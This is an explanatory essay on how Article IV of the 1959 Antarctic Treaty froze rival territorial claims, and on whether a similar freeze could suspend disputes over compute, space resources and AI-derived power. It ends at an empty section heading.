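# The Antarctic Treaty's Freeze on Territorial Claims as a Model for Suspending Disputed Claims in the AI Era

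## What was in dispute in Antarctica, and what could be in dispute in the AI era?

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it came into force on 23 June 1961. It reserves the area south of latitude 60° South for peaceful purposes and scientific research. Seven of the signatories (Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom) already claimed parts of the continent. The other five (Belgium, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States) recognised none of those claims. Article IV lets every state keep its position for as long as the treaty lasts, but not improve on it. Lawyers and diplomats usually call this a freeze, and *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026), a study of Antarctic decision-making, also describes the treaty as having frozen the competing claims without settling sovereignty.

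Advanced AI may produce similar disputes, in which powerful states want incompatible things and nobody can yet say what a fair division would be. Whether a freeze like the Antarctic Treaty's would work for them depends a good deal on exactly what the twelve states set aside in 1959.

### The seven claims and the two reservations

A claim, in the sense that matters here, is an assertion of a right to territory, resources or authority that others may refuse to recognise. Britain made the first formal claim in Antarctica in 1908, when a royal decree put Graham Land and several island groups under the governor of the Falkland Islands. Six other governments followed. By the Second World War, according to Beck (1994), in *Who Owns Antarctica?*, the seven claimant states between them asserted sovereignty over 80 to 90 per cent of the continent. Most of them drew their claims as slices of a pie,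 with lines of longitude running to the South Pole. Beck gives these dates and limits:

| Claimant state | Announced | Sector | Area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1908, 1917 | 20°W–80°W | 700,000 |
| New Zealand | 1923 | 160°E–150°W | 175,000 |
| France | 1924, defined 1933–38 | 136°E–142°E | 150,000 |
| Australia | 1933–36 | 45°E–160°E, except the French sector | 2.4 million |
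| Norway | 1939 | 20°W–45°E | left undefined |
| Chile | 1940 | 53°W–90°W | 500,000 |
| Argentina | 1943–47 | 25°W–74°W | 550,000 |

The date of Argentina's claim is also disputed. According to Britain's account in the International Court of Justice's *Antarctica Cases (United Kingdom v. Argentina; United Kingdom v. Chile)* (1955), Argentina claimed one island group in 1925, another in 1927 and the whole British sector around 1937, and set the present western limit of its claim only in September 1946.

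Britain, Chile and Argentina made overlapping claims to the Antarctic Peninsula, which reaches towards South America. All three claims coincide between 53° and 74° West. Britain or Chile also claims every part of Argentina's sector. The only strip Britain claims alone is from 20° to 25° West, and the only one Chile claims alone is from 80° to 90° West. Elsewhere, neighbouring claimants had settled their borders by the late 1930s. No state has ever formally claimed the sector between 90° and 150° West, the largest piece of unclaimed land on Earth.

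Every side's legal arguments were weak. Under the ordinary rules, discovering unowned land gives a state only a provisional right, which it must complete by occupying the land. States disagreed about what counted as occupying an ice sheet. Britain pointed to its whaling licences and to the magistrate it sent to Deception Island every summer from 1910 to 1930. Argentina and Chile relied on papal grants of the 1490s, which they said they had inherited from Spain, and on their proximity to Antarctica. Claimants also often cited a 1928 arbitration over the island of Palmas, which accepted that a state need not exercise its authority constantly or throughout a territory, especially an uninhabited one.

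Under these rules, almost anything a government did, or its silence, could later count for or against it. In 1909 the Argentine foreign minister sent a note thanking Britain for a copy of the gazette that listed the South Orkney Islands as a British dependency. In 1955 British lawyers cited the note as evidence that Argentina had accepted British title. Careful governments therefore protested every rival act and kept people in Antarctica. Britain set up permanent stations from 1943 to strengthen its hold, and other claimants did the same.

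The United States took a different position. In 1924 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes declared that discovery, even with a formal taking of possession, does not support a valid claim unless actual settlement follows. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) traces a second element of the policy to 1934, when American diplomats began refusing to recognise anyone's claim while reserving, often in the same letter, whatever rights their own country might have. For about two decades the United States quietly built up a case for a claim of its own, but never used it. In 1938 Secretary of State Cordell Hull told the explorer Lincoln Ellsworth that it seemed appropriate for him, as a private citizen, to claim new land for the United States, but then declined to put the advice in writing.

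The Soviet Union took much the same position. In June 1958 it reserved all rights based on the discoveries of Russian navigators, including the right to make a territorial claim. Past activity that could support a claim a state has not made is called a basis of claim. The dispute therefore had two layers. Claimants quarrelled with one another over the Peninsula, and two superpowers denied that anyone owned territory in Antarctica while reserving the right to claim it themselves.

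### Warships, a court case and a year of science

After the war, navies became involved in the rivalry on the Peninsula. In notes reprinted in *Antarctic Claims*, Britain complained that Argentine and Chilean warships had entered the area it administered two summers running, from late 1946 to early 1948. The United States tried to end the quarrel in August 1948 by proposing a limited form of international administration to the seven claimants. Britain accepted in principle, New Zealand was willing to discuss it, and the others refused.

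Chile refused and made a counter-proposal, which the American ambassador in Santiago reported in *The Ambassador in Chile (Bowers) to the Secretary of State* (Bowers, 1948). The interested states would exchange scientific data and declare that new bases and expeditions "would not constitute [a] basis [to] strengthen future claims". The agreement would run for five years or more, to leave time to study a final solution. Julio Escudero, a professor and former legal adviser to the Chilean foreign ministry, wrote the plan. A note to a State Department memorandum by Hulley (1949) records that Escudero had presented it to American officials that July, with a term of five or ten years. The plan was not adopted at the time, but the United States accepted the core of it a decade later.

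The three Peninsula rivals reached a more limited understanding in January 1949, when they told one another that they foresaw no need to send warships south of 60°S that season, apart from routine movements. The text, printed in *Territorial Claims in the Antarctic*, does not address anyone's claim. The three countries renewed the understanding every year until the treaty came into force.

It did not stop trouble on land. In February 1952, at Hope Bay on the tip of the Peninsula, Argentine servicemen fired over the heads of a British party that had come to rebuild a station. The governor of the Falkland Islands cabled London that "this presumably constitutes an act of war", according to History Today's *A Cold War*. The two governments closed the matter with an exchange of notes. A year later British marines landed on Deception Island to expel an Argentine occupation. They found a sergeant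 and a corporal who were happy to be sent home, according to The Independent's *Churchill sent frigate to foil 'invasion' of Falkland Islands by two Argentinians*. Both governments had put armed men on the same small island over a dispute that neither could drop.

Britain then filed applications against Argentina and Chile at the International Court of Justice in The Hague on 4 May 1955. The Court can decide a dispute between states only if both sides accept its authority. Chile declined in July and Argentina in August. The International Court of Justice's *Antarctica (United Kingdom v. Argentina)* records that the Court struck both cases off its list on 16 March 1956. No judge has ever ruled on who owns any part of the continent.

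Twelve states, including the superpowers and all seven claimants, took part in the Antarctic work of the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Argentina and Chile stated beforehand that the research would give nobody territorial rights. On that understanding, the states built stations and their scientists shared data. When the United States invited the other eleven states to negotiate in 1958, all of them agreed. Muntean gives two reasons why this invitation succeeded when the offer of 1948 had failed. The states had cooperated on research, and the United States had now adopted Escudero's idea that claimants could keep their claims and refrain from enforcing them.

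### Giving up a claim, deciding it, or leaving it alone

Two sisters each believe that their late father left the house to her. One moves in. She now has control, the practical ability to use a thing and keep others out. Title, the legal right of ownership, may still belong to either sister, because moving in does not decide it.

The sisters can end the dispute for good through a definitive settlement. One can renounce her claim, as Japan in effect renounced any Antarctic claim in the 1951 peace treaty. A court can rule, which is what Britain wanted from The Hague. Or the sisters can sign a deed that divides the property. If neither will give way and neither trusts the court, they can suspend the question by agreeing to leave it undecided for a time, without giving up, granting or rejecting either claim.

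Suppose two sisters dispute the ownership of a house, and only one of them lives in it. If they agree only to decide later, the delay favors the sister inside, because in many legal systems long and open occupation can become ownership. The other sister would then have a reason to move in now. To remove that incentive, they must also agree that neither the years spent in the house nor the money spent on its roof will count when the question comes up again. Chile's 1948 wording had this purpose, and it is why stations on the Antarctic Peninsula stopped strengthening a country's legal claim once the treaty was in force.

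Suspending a dispute over title leaves control largely unchanged. If two sisters suspend a dispute over a house, the one living there still has the house. In Antarctica this did very little harm to other states, because no state could fence off much of a frozen continent of 5.5 million square miles, and there was not much there to take. How well the model applies to AI depends heavily on whether the same is true of the things AI may put in dispute.

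### What advanced AI could put in dispute

Most of the possible disputes in the AI era depend on a forecast of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research itself, so that decades of progress may happen in a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the case for expecting one. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If current trends held until AI research effort matched human effort, AI effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, through cheaper and better models and more chips to run them on. The paper concludes that a century's worth of technological progress could arrive in under ten years. The forecast depends most on the assumption, which skeptics will challenge, that the trends last until AI matches human researchers.

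If something like this happens, at least three things could come under rival claims.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. A state with plenty of it might claim the right to build as much as it can pay for, while its rivals might claim a right to cap that growth or to have a share. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), already contains a claim of this type. It would reserve to its members the right to own or operate chips that could, without supervision, lead to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

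Unowned resources are chiefly the energy and materials of space. The country or company that reaches them first might claim them and exclude everyone who cannot yet get there. The sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), a later essay from the same group, warns that a brief technological lead could become permanent material superiority in this way, without any fighting.

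AI-derived power is the economic, military or political advantage that a state, company or group gains from having more capable AI than others. The holder might claim the authority to act on that advantage, and other states or the holder's own citizens might claim a say in how it is used and a share of the proceeds. In the same essay, Forethought suggests that whoever controls superintelligence might "organically evolve into something akin to a world government".

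Space resources, chips and AI-derived power all differ from Antarctic territory. Space resources look most like it, since nobody holds them yet. Chips already have owners whose title is not in doubt, and others would contest how many more those owners may build. AI-derived power is nearly all control, and hardly something anyone can have title to.

### Why keep decisions open, and who has proposed it

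Researchers who expect an intelligence explosion worry that people will have to make lasting choices faster than their institutions can handle. The Forethought paper illustrates this by replaying the twentieth century at ten times the pace. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Some of the coming choices, such as who gets the resources of space, may be very hard to undo. The later essay argues that nobody is currently wise enough to know who should get those resources or what rights AI systems should have. It recommends putting off large-scale use of space resources, writing expiry dates into new laws and institutions, and slowing the intelligence explosion where possible. It also warns that many of its ideas will probably turn out to be misguided or even harmful.

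The essay concedes part of the objection that a delay binds only those who observe it. During very fast progress, a state that broke its word for a few months might leap past its rivals before they noticed. The essay replies that modern spying would probably expose a cheat before long, and that leaders on all sides have reason to fear an economy that doubles every six months. That may be enough to sustain a pause, but it does not settle what happens to the parties' relative positions while they wait. A state that falls further behind each month has the same complaint as the sister outside the house.

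The Antarctic freeze addresses that complaint, yet few people seem to have applied it to AI. Writers on space law do invoke it. New Space Economy, a trade website, notes that Antarctica often comes up in arguments about owning the Moon, because both regimes separate physical presence from legal ownership. Writers on AI treaties look mostly to other models. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 nuclear arms reduction treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as perhaps the closest precedent for what it proposes. The draft superintelligence agreement bases its opening article on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The survey *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists proposals that borrow from the international bodies for atomic energy, civil aviation, climate science and particle physics.

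Two web searches and one search of a preprint archive turned up no treaty text that applies Article IV to AI, but these searches were too limited to show that none exists. The preference for arms control makes sense because most of these papers propose limits on what anyone may build. For that purpose, a cap with inspectors is a more natural starting point than an agreement to disagree about who is entitled to what.

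## How does Article IV set claims aside without deciding them?

The core of the Antarctic freeze is Article IV, which has two paragraphs and runs to about 150 words in the National Archives of Australia's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959). Under paragraph 1, a state that joins the treaty gives up no position it already holds. Under paragraph 2, nothing the parties do in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can help or harm a claim. Neither paragraph would have worked well alone, because a claimant might have feared that signing was itself a surrender without paragraph 1, and every state would have kept its claim and gone on building stations to improve it without paragraph 2.

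### What a state keeps when it signs

Paragraph 1 is what lawyers call a without-prejudice clause, meaning that signing the treaty and acting under it do not change any party's legal position. It has three sub-paragraphs, one for each position that governments held in 1959.

Sub-paragraph (a) protects the seven claimant states by providing that nothing in the treaty counts as "a renunciation" of rights or claims they had already asserted. They needed this because much of the treaty looks like something only a non-owner would accept. *The USA, the Antarctic Treaty, and Territorial Claims* (Hinkley, 1988) explains that a state asserting sovereignty asserts the right to keep foreigners out or to admit them on its own terms. Yet the treaty gives the parties freedom of research across the continent and lets inspectors from other countries enter any station. Without sub-paragraph (a), rival states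 could have cited Argentina's signature as proof that it had stopped behaving like an owner.

Sub-paragraph (b) suits the United States and the Soviet Union, which had announced no claim but wanted to keep the option of making one. It protects "any basis of claim" that a party "may have", whether from its own activities, from those of its nationals, "or otherwise". The word "may" lets the United States keep whatever case it had built up, including through private explorers such as Lincoln Ellsworth, without requiring the other parties to concede that the case exists.

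Sub-paragraph (c) covers each party's position on the others' claims. The Soviet Union could sign alongside Australia without accepting Australia's title, and Australia could sign without weakening that title. The clause covers recognition as well as non-recognition, since some claimants accept one another's sectors. *Sovereignty*, a lecture on polar law (Jabour, 2011), counts four states that recognise Australia's claim: Britain, France, New Zealand and Norway, which are all claimants themselves.

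Article IV leaves open whether anyone can own Antarctica. In Jabour's summary, "it means all things to all people". Van der Essen, a Belgian negotiator quoted by Beck, called it "legal acrobatics which poorly conceal an internal contradiction". The contradiction is real, because a visitor to the French sector is either on French soil or not, and claimants and non-claimants cannot both be right about it. The arrangement depends on people being able to work in Antarctica for years without anyone having to answer that question.

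### Why nothing done since 1961 counts

Paragraph 2 suspends a rule of international law under which possession can turn into ownership. A state can acquire land that belongs to nobody by occupying it. It can sometimes also acquire another state's land by governing it openly for a long time without objection, which lawyers call prescription. In 1933, when Denmark and Norway disputed eastern Greenland, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state relying on continued authority, rather than on something like a deed of transfer, must show that it intended to act as sovereign and actually exercised some authority. Jabour notes that some acts carry more weight than others, and that trying criminals ranks high. If two states dispute the same land, the judges compare who kept foreigners out, who ran a reasonable administration and perhaps whom other states recognised.

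A state that does nothing also weakens its claim over time. Discovery gives a provisional right that lasts only for a reasonable period, and according to Hinkley nobody can say in general how long that is. This is why states set up stations and sent protest notes in the 1940s and 1950s.

The first sentence of paragraph 2 sets out a no-gain rule, under which nothing done in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can be a ground for "asserting, supporting or denying a claim" or create sovereign rights. The word "denying" matters as much as "supporting". If the rule covered only support, a state could not strengthen its own claim but could still attack a neighbour's, for instance by pointing out that the neighbour had closed its stations and left. As the rule stands, and as Beck also reads it, a new base cannot strengthen a claim and inaction cannot weaken one.

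Courts use a similar device in territorial cases. The judges may choose a critical date, usually when the dispute had taken shape, and disregard what the parties did later to improve their case. Article IV works like a critical date that the parties agreed on in advance. Beck writes that, for legal purposes, the clock stopped in June 1961, when the treaty came into force.

Activities in Antarctica could still count towards a claim after the treaty was signed. Hayton (1960), in *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959*, pointed out that the informal agreement to draw no political gain from the International Geophysical Year had lapsed when the research year ended. From 1 January 1959 until the treaty came into force, unless the governments agreed otherwise, their activities in Antarctica would receive "full credit" towards a claim. A determined government therefore had almost two and a half years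 in which it could have hurried to build stations.

A court could also choose an earlier critical date for a particular dispute, and might well do so for the Antarctic Peninsula, where Britain, Argentina and Chile had been arguing since the 1940s. June 1961 is only the latest date a party can use. For anything before then, Beck explains, the main issue would be whether a state acquired sovereignty at the time, not whether its claim would meet modern standards. A whaling licence from 1910 might therefore count for more than the same licence would today.

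It is less certain whether the no-gain rule would outlive the treaty. Its wording depends on when a state acts, not when it makes its argument. A station that opened in 1989 is an activity "taking place while the present Treaty is in force", even if its owner first cites it decades later, after the treaty has ended. On this reading, no state can build a case during the freeze and use it afterwards. A state that had left the treaty might answer that the rule lapsed with the treaty. The first reading is the natural one and seems better. It matters because if activity during the freeze began to count once the freeze ended, every party would have a reason to build now.

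Under the second sentence of paragraph 2, no party may assert a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty is in force. The United States and Russia can keep a basis of claim but cannot turn it into a claim. No party can claim the unclaimed sector, which includes Marie Byrd Land, the subject of a new argument in 2026.

States outside the treaty have not agreed to any of this. Under Article X, each party promises "appropriate efforts", consistent with the United Nations Charter, to see that no one acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles or purposes. Hayton observed that "no one" obviously includes outsiders. But the promise binds only the parties, so an outsider could still announce a claim.

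### A Chinese station in the Australian sector

China joined the treaty in 1983. In 1989 it opened Zhongshan station on the coast of East Antarctica at about 76° East, well inside the sector that Australia claims.

Under the ordinary rules, Australia would have had to react, because each year of silence would have weakened its case. It could have protested or insisted that China apply for permission, and as a last resort it might have tried to remove the station. China would have had a reason to act like a government there, with a post office and a magistrate. Under Article IV, none of this would help or harm either country's legal position on the territory.

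If the treaty ended and a tribunal had to decide who owned the site, China could not argue that decades of continuous occupation had given it title. Nor could it argue that Australia had lost its title by leaving the Chinese alone. The protection for a basis of claim would hardly help China, which ran no Antarctic stations before 1961. Its best argument, which any state could make, would be that Australia never had good title because it claimed an enormous area in the 1930s while occupying almost none of it. Both sides could still use evidence from before June 1961.

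Australia would rely on the same period. It opened Mawson station in 1954 and Davis station in 1957, and both count in its favour because they came before the treaty, but the decades it has run them since then do not. It could not cite Zhongshan as a station that exists by Australian permission, and its own later laws would not help either, though they are quite extensive. Australia's Antarctic sector is subject to the civil law of the Australian capital territory and the criminal law of Jervis Bay, a small territory on the coast of New South Wales. According to Jabour, Australia's 1980 act on the Antarctic environment covers Australians anywhere in Antarctica and foreigners inside the Australian sector. On paper, that includes the staff of Zhongshan. Australia's claim is no weaker if China ignores the act or Australia does not enforce it.

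A station still brings some advantages. China controls the site at Zhongshan, and Article IV does not affect that control. A station can also help a state qualify to take part in decisions at the treaty's meetings, a right held by the Consultative Parties. The twelve original signatories have that status permanently. A state that joined later has it only while it conducts "substantial research activity", and the treaty gives setting up a station as an example. Zhongshan therefore helps China remain a Consultative Party, although it adds nothing to any Chinese title to territory.

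### The limits of the area, and whose law applies in it

Several other articles let everyday work go on without settling who owns the territory. Article VI applies the treaty to the area south of 60° South, "including all ice shelves". Ice shelves, which are thick sheets of floating ice attached to the land, make up about a tenth of Antarctica's ice by area. *Sovereignty in Antarctica* (Bernhardt, 1975) recounts how lawyers had long disagreed about whether such ice was land or sea. The polar lawyer Gustav Smedal argued in 1931 that the Ross ice barrier should be treated as land, because its floating and grounded parts look alike and ships cannot cross either. The treaty covers the shelves without declaring them to be land.

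Article VI also preserves every state's rights on the high seas south of 60°. It does not define where the high seas begin, and could hardly have done so, because that depends on whether the coast belongs to a state. The high seas start at the shore unless a state owns the coast, in which case a belt of national waters lies in between. Australia and Russia can therefore both accept Article VI and disagree about the legal status of the water a mile off Zhongshan. Jabour sees a possible contradiction in an article that includes the ice shelves but preserves rights on the high seas.

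Crime raises the same difficulty on land. A claimant would normally expect to try anyone who commits an offence in its sector, and a non-claimant would refuse to hand its people over. Under Article VIII, observers who carry out inspections, scientists exchanged between expeditions and stations, and the staff accompanying either group answer only to their country of nationality for what they do in Antarctica while exercising their functions. This rule applies regardless of who owns the territory, so an Argentine observer at a British station remains under Argentine law.

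Article VIII's exception is narrow and does not cover tourists, or the cooks and pilots at an ordinary national station. It also does not obviously cover a scientist who works at her own country's station, because she is not on exchange. For everyone outside the two groups, the article preserves the parties' "respective positions" on jurisdiction, and if a dispute arises, the countries concerned must consult immediately and look for a solution they can all accept. Jabour infers that tourists and unofficial visitors should also come under their own national laws, because the article does not specifically exclude anyone. That rule may be sensible, but it goes further than the text, which leaves jurisdiction over "all other persons" undecided.

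Suppose a Canadian tourist injures a Polish cook on the Antarctic Peninsula. Britain, Argentina and Chile each claim the area as their territory. Canada could assert jurisdiction over its citizen, and Poland might do so on behalf of the victim. The treaty requires the governments to talk but does not specify who has jurisdiction. Hayton noticed a version of this problem within months of the signing, when very few people went to Antarctica. Beck reports that about 8,460 tourists visited in 1992–93, more than the number of scientists.

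A whaling case shows what can happen when someone asks a court to fill the gap. In 2005 the campaign group Humane Society International sued a Japanese company, Kyodo Senpaku Kaisha, in the Federal Court of Australia for killing whales in waters that Australia claims off its Antarctic sector. The Australian government at first opposed the suit because it preferred diplomacy, but a new government later dropped the objection. In January 2008 the court declared that the company had broken Australian law and ordered it to stop. Jabour, who lists unenforceability among the risks of such cases, asked her students to decide whether Article IV permits or forbids this type of judgment. Both answers have some support. Australia gave up none of its claim when it signed, so it can go on applying its law. But enforcing the law is among the strongest evidence of sovereignty, and under the no-gain rule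 this judgment cannot be used to support Australia's claim.

A party also cannot force the question of sovereignty into an international court. Article XI allows a dispute about the treaty to go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to that dispute agrees. According to Hayton, the United States and Britain were among the states that wanted some compulsory jurisdiction, but the Soviet Union and the Latin American countries refused it. Their refusal probably protected the freeze, because a state might otherwise have brought a case about, say, the meaning of "enlargement" and obtained a ruling on who owned what.

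### How the idea travelled from Santiago to Washington

The American plan of 1948 would have replaced the claims. A note in *Antarctica* (Hulley, 1950), a State Department memorandum, describes the plan as a trusteeship and a condominium, combining supervised international administration with joint sovereignty. Chile rejected it, citing the history of Spitsbergen, the Arctic archipelago that had ended up under Norwegian rule. Chile regarded Spitsbergen as a failed condominium and told the Americans that the islands were to Norway what the South American part of Antarctica was to Chile. Foreign Minister Germán Riesco added, in the talk that Bowers reported, that no Chilean government could abandon the claims without a serious clash with public opinion. He thought it better to leave a settlement until the world's crises were over.

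Julio Escudero therefore made a counter-proposal for a freeze of five or ten years, during which new bases would not strengthen anyone's claim. Washington did not accept it at once. In March 1949 Benjamin Hulley, the official who handled the subject, told a British diplomat that replies to the American plan were mostly negative and that his department was reworking the Chilean proposal, chiefly as a scheme for scientific cooperation. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Hulley (1949) recorded doubt about whether to keep "the Chilean idea of a moratorium on claims". The United States was also still considering announcing its own claim that year, though one worry was that the Soviet Union would immediately do the same.

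By January 1950 the department had a revised draft, which it handed to the Chilean embassy. The draft left out whaling, which the Americans thought belonged under the international whaling convention. British officials had already seen the text and obtained changes, and Hulley warned colleagues not to mention this to the Chileans. The Americans then hesitated to circulate the draft to the other claimants. In June 1950 the Soviet Union informed the governments concerned that it would not accept any regime for Antarctica decided without its participation. After that, a truce limited to the claimants and the United States could not have settled much.

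The United States came to accept Escudero's approach slowly and, according to *Thirty-Seven Degrees Frigid* (2003), out of necessity, to avoid further political disputes with the countries that had refused to renounce their rights. When Washington was considering a conference later in the decade, the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* described a possible treaty that would leave existing claims unprejudiced and might also forbid changing them or asserting new ones. These terms are close to paragraph 1 of Article IV and the last sentence of paragraph 2. Article IV's no-gain rule more closely resembles the Chilean offer of 1948.

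Preparatory talks ran from May 1958 to October 1959 (Beck, 1985, *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59*). At the Soviet embassy in May 1959, Ambassador Mikhail Menshikov suggested that the Soviet Union and the United States settle every possible disagreement between them before the formal conference. The American side entirely agreed, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959). By then Washington had moved from tolerating a freeze to requiring one. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* lists "freezing" the legal status quo among the provisions without which the United States would not sign, alongside peaceful use, inspection and free research. The conference opened on 15 October and produced a signed treaty in under seven weeks.

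### No expiry date, and a slow way out

Escudero's freeze would have ended on a known date, and the Chilean government intended the time to be used for studying a final settlement. The treaty has no expiry date and no timetable for a settlement, but it does not expressly say that the freeze will last indefinitely. Beck reports that Argentina and Chile refused to put that in writing because they feared it would qualify their rights. The phrase "for ever" in the preamble refers to the peaceful use of Antarctica, not to how long the claims stay frozen.

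Under Article XII, the Consultative Parties can amend the treaty at any time by unanimous agreement. An amendment takes effect once all of them have ratified it. Other parties then have two years to ratify it, and any that don't are considered to have withdrawn from the treaty.

Since 23 June 1991, thirty years after the treaty came into force, any Consultative Party has also been able to call a conference of all parties to review how the treaty works. The conference can approve an amendment by a majority of the parties present, as long as that includes a majority of the Consultative Parties. But the amendment still takes effect only if every Consultative Party ratifies it. If that has not happened within two years of the text going out to governments, any party may give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years after the notice.

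A state that wants to leave by this route therefore needs a conference, a majority for some amendment, and then a failure to ratify that amendment. It must also wait at least four years from the day the amendment is circulated. Hayton noted that the original signatories had no way out for the first thirty years. A Consultative Party that had joined later could leave by stopping its research, losing its vote, and then declining to ratify the next amendment.

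Some lawyers nevertheless wrote as if the treaty might expire. Hinkley quotes the American polar specialist Christopher Joyner on what would follow "should the Antarctic Treaty expire in 1991". Nothing in Article XII could have made it expire that year. No state asked for a review conference when the thirty years ended, and the treaty continued as before.

### The same formula at sea

The parties faced the ownership question again when they negotiated rules for fishing. In most of the world, the state that owns a coast controls the fishing off it, so a fisheries agreement for Antarctica had to deal with coasts whose ownership the parties disputed. They did this in Article IV of the Convention on the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources, which they adopted in Canberra in May 1980. The article binds every member, including those that never joined the Antarctic Treaty, to Articles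 IV and VI of that treaty, and it repeats the no-gain rule. It also provides that nothing in the convention prejudices any right or claim to exercise "coastal state jurisdiction" within the area the convention covers.

That area is larger than the treaty's. It extends north of 60° South to the Antarctic Convergence, the line where cold polar water meets warmer seas, and includes several islands whose ownership nobody contests, such as France's Kerguelen and Crozet islands. France can read the words about coastal states as covering the waters off both Kerguelen and its sector of the continent. The United States can read them as covering only the waters off Kerguelen, since in its view the continent has no coastal states. Under what diplomats called the bifocal approach, both governments signed the same text and neither had to correct the other's reading.

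France also wanted to keep its own fishing rules around Kerguelen and Crozet. The conference chairman made a formal statement allowing this and extending the same treatment to other islands in the area whose sovereignty all parties recognise. This solution does not help with South Georgia, which lies north of 60° South and which both Britain and Argentina claim.

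## Why did rivals accept the freeze, and why has it held?

Most of the governments that signed in 1959 would have preferred something else. The claimants wanted recognition, the United States had wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of Antarctica, and the Soviet Union would have liked every claim declared void. Beck, in *Fifty years on*, quotes John Heap, who spent nearly thirty years on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office and named a "fear of chaos" over the claims as a main reason for the treaty. He thought the parties gained little from it and signed because of what they stood to lose without it. Beck adds that governments cared more about denying Antarctica to a rival than about using it.

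### What each government was afraid of

The seven claimants faced the threat of new claims from the superpowers. Soviet expeditions had put all their stations in the Australian sector. The Americans had built one at the South Pole, where the sectors meet, which Klotz (1990), in *America on the Ice*, says gave the United States a foothold in every claim. In its May 1958 invitation to negotiate, the United States again reserved the right to claim territory. Klotz reads that as pressure, since governments that refused to negotiate might have to deal with an American claim instead. Article IV removed the danger of new claims from either superpower. In return, the claimants had to admit foreigners to their sectors, whom they could not have kept out anyway.

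For Argentina and Chile, the quarrel also involved national pride. Howkins (2008), in *Frozen Empires*, traces the Peninsula dispute to a clash between British imperialism and South American nationalism, and treats it as part of the history of decolonisation. A freeze did not require anyone to give way, whereas a compromise over land would, if Howkins is right, have looked in Buenos Aires like giving way to a colonial power.

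The countries nearest to Antarctica also feared nuclear fallout, but American negotiators wanted to allow nuclear explosions for scientific purposes. According to *Cold Calculations*, a history of the American role in the treaty, Argentina was the first to raise the issue at the Washington conference, and by mid-November it refused to accept any treaty that did not address it. Erratic Soviet behaviour did even more to change American minds. Article V bans all nuclear explosions in Antarctica and the disposal of radioactive waste there.

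American policy had been very different two years earlier. A 1957 draft in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957* favoured a formal American claim, recognition of friendly countries' claims, and a settlement that would "exclude our most probable enemies". The National Security Council (1957) discussed announcing the claim once the International Geophysical Year was no longer an obstacle, while Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained about the policy's cost to his department.

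Klotz reports that the US Defense Department wanted hostile powers kept out of Antarctica because of the Drake Passage, the stretch of sea between South America and the Antarctic Peninsula. If an enemy closed the Panama Canal in wartime, ships moving between the east and west coasts of the Americas would have to go that way. The Peninsula dispute also embarrassed the United States, because it set two of its South American allies, Argentina and Chile, against Britain. The two countries even argued that the Rio Treaty, the 1947 defence pact of the Americas, might oblige the United States to help them against British threats.

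By 1958 it was too late to exclude the Soviet Union, which already had stations in Antarctica. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had sympathised with the plan to claim territory and shut the Soviets out, but he gave it up because he saw no way to remove them without force, and because a large American claim would immediately have provoked others. The navy was less willing to abandon the plan. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records Admiral Burke's complaint about the money his service was spending at McMurdo, in the sector New Zealand claims. He feared that the United States was "building a house on someone else's lot". The treaty guaranteed that American scientists could go on using the site, though it did not give the United States title to it.

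The Soviet Union's aims were easier to satisfy. In a February 1958 estimate, the CIA judged that Moscow wanted unhampered access for its scientists and a status no lower than any other country's. The agency expected economic interests to matter little, and it had no evidence of any current Soviet military interest in the continent beyond the possible uses of scientific data. It also thought Moscow was better off reserving all its rights than making a claim, which would have limited where its expeditions could work and started a quarrel with Australia. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union kept its reservation, could go anywhere in Antarctica, and had the same vote as Britain or the United States.

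Belgium, Japan and South Africa had the least at stake, and their main risk was being left out. A US State Department position paper for the conference named only the seven claimants and the Soviet Union as essential parties, and in January 1958 American officials were still asking whether Japan should take part. By signing, the three countries got access to the whole continent and a permanent vote.

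The timing was lucky. Beck points out that the twelve countries signed the treaty about five months before the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations between the superpowers collapsed. Few people expected the arrangement to be permanent. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice*, written during the conference, called it "a temporary freeze".

### A continent with little to take

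The simplest explanation for why the freeze has lasted is that Antarctica was not worth fighting over. James Byrnes, Secretary of State just after the Second World War, told reporters that Antarctic questions were "not very important". In 1958, CIA analysts noted how hard it would be to reach, extract and process any minerals. Whales were the only resource that ships were taking in quantity. They were caught on the high seas, where Article VI left every state's rights unchanged, so the freeze never required anyone to give up a profitable business.

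But Antarctica offered just as little wealth in the early 1950s, and that was not enough to stop Britain and Argentina from clashing at Hope Bay and on Deception Island. Governments were competing for the prestige of owning the land and for what it might one day be worth.

A suspension of claims seems easier to keep when the territory has few valuable resources. In 1872 Russia and Sweden-Norway agreed to leave Spitsbergen without an owner and open to everybody. This worked tolerably well until around 1900, when companies found coal there and began to dispute one another's mining claims, with no authority on the islands to settle them. Antarctica has not had an equivalent shock. When its minerals began to look valuable in the 1980s, the treaty parties negotiated for years and eventually banned mining, so nobody knows how well the freeze would hold if a mine opened.

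### Stations that stopped earning title

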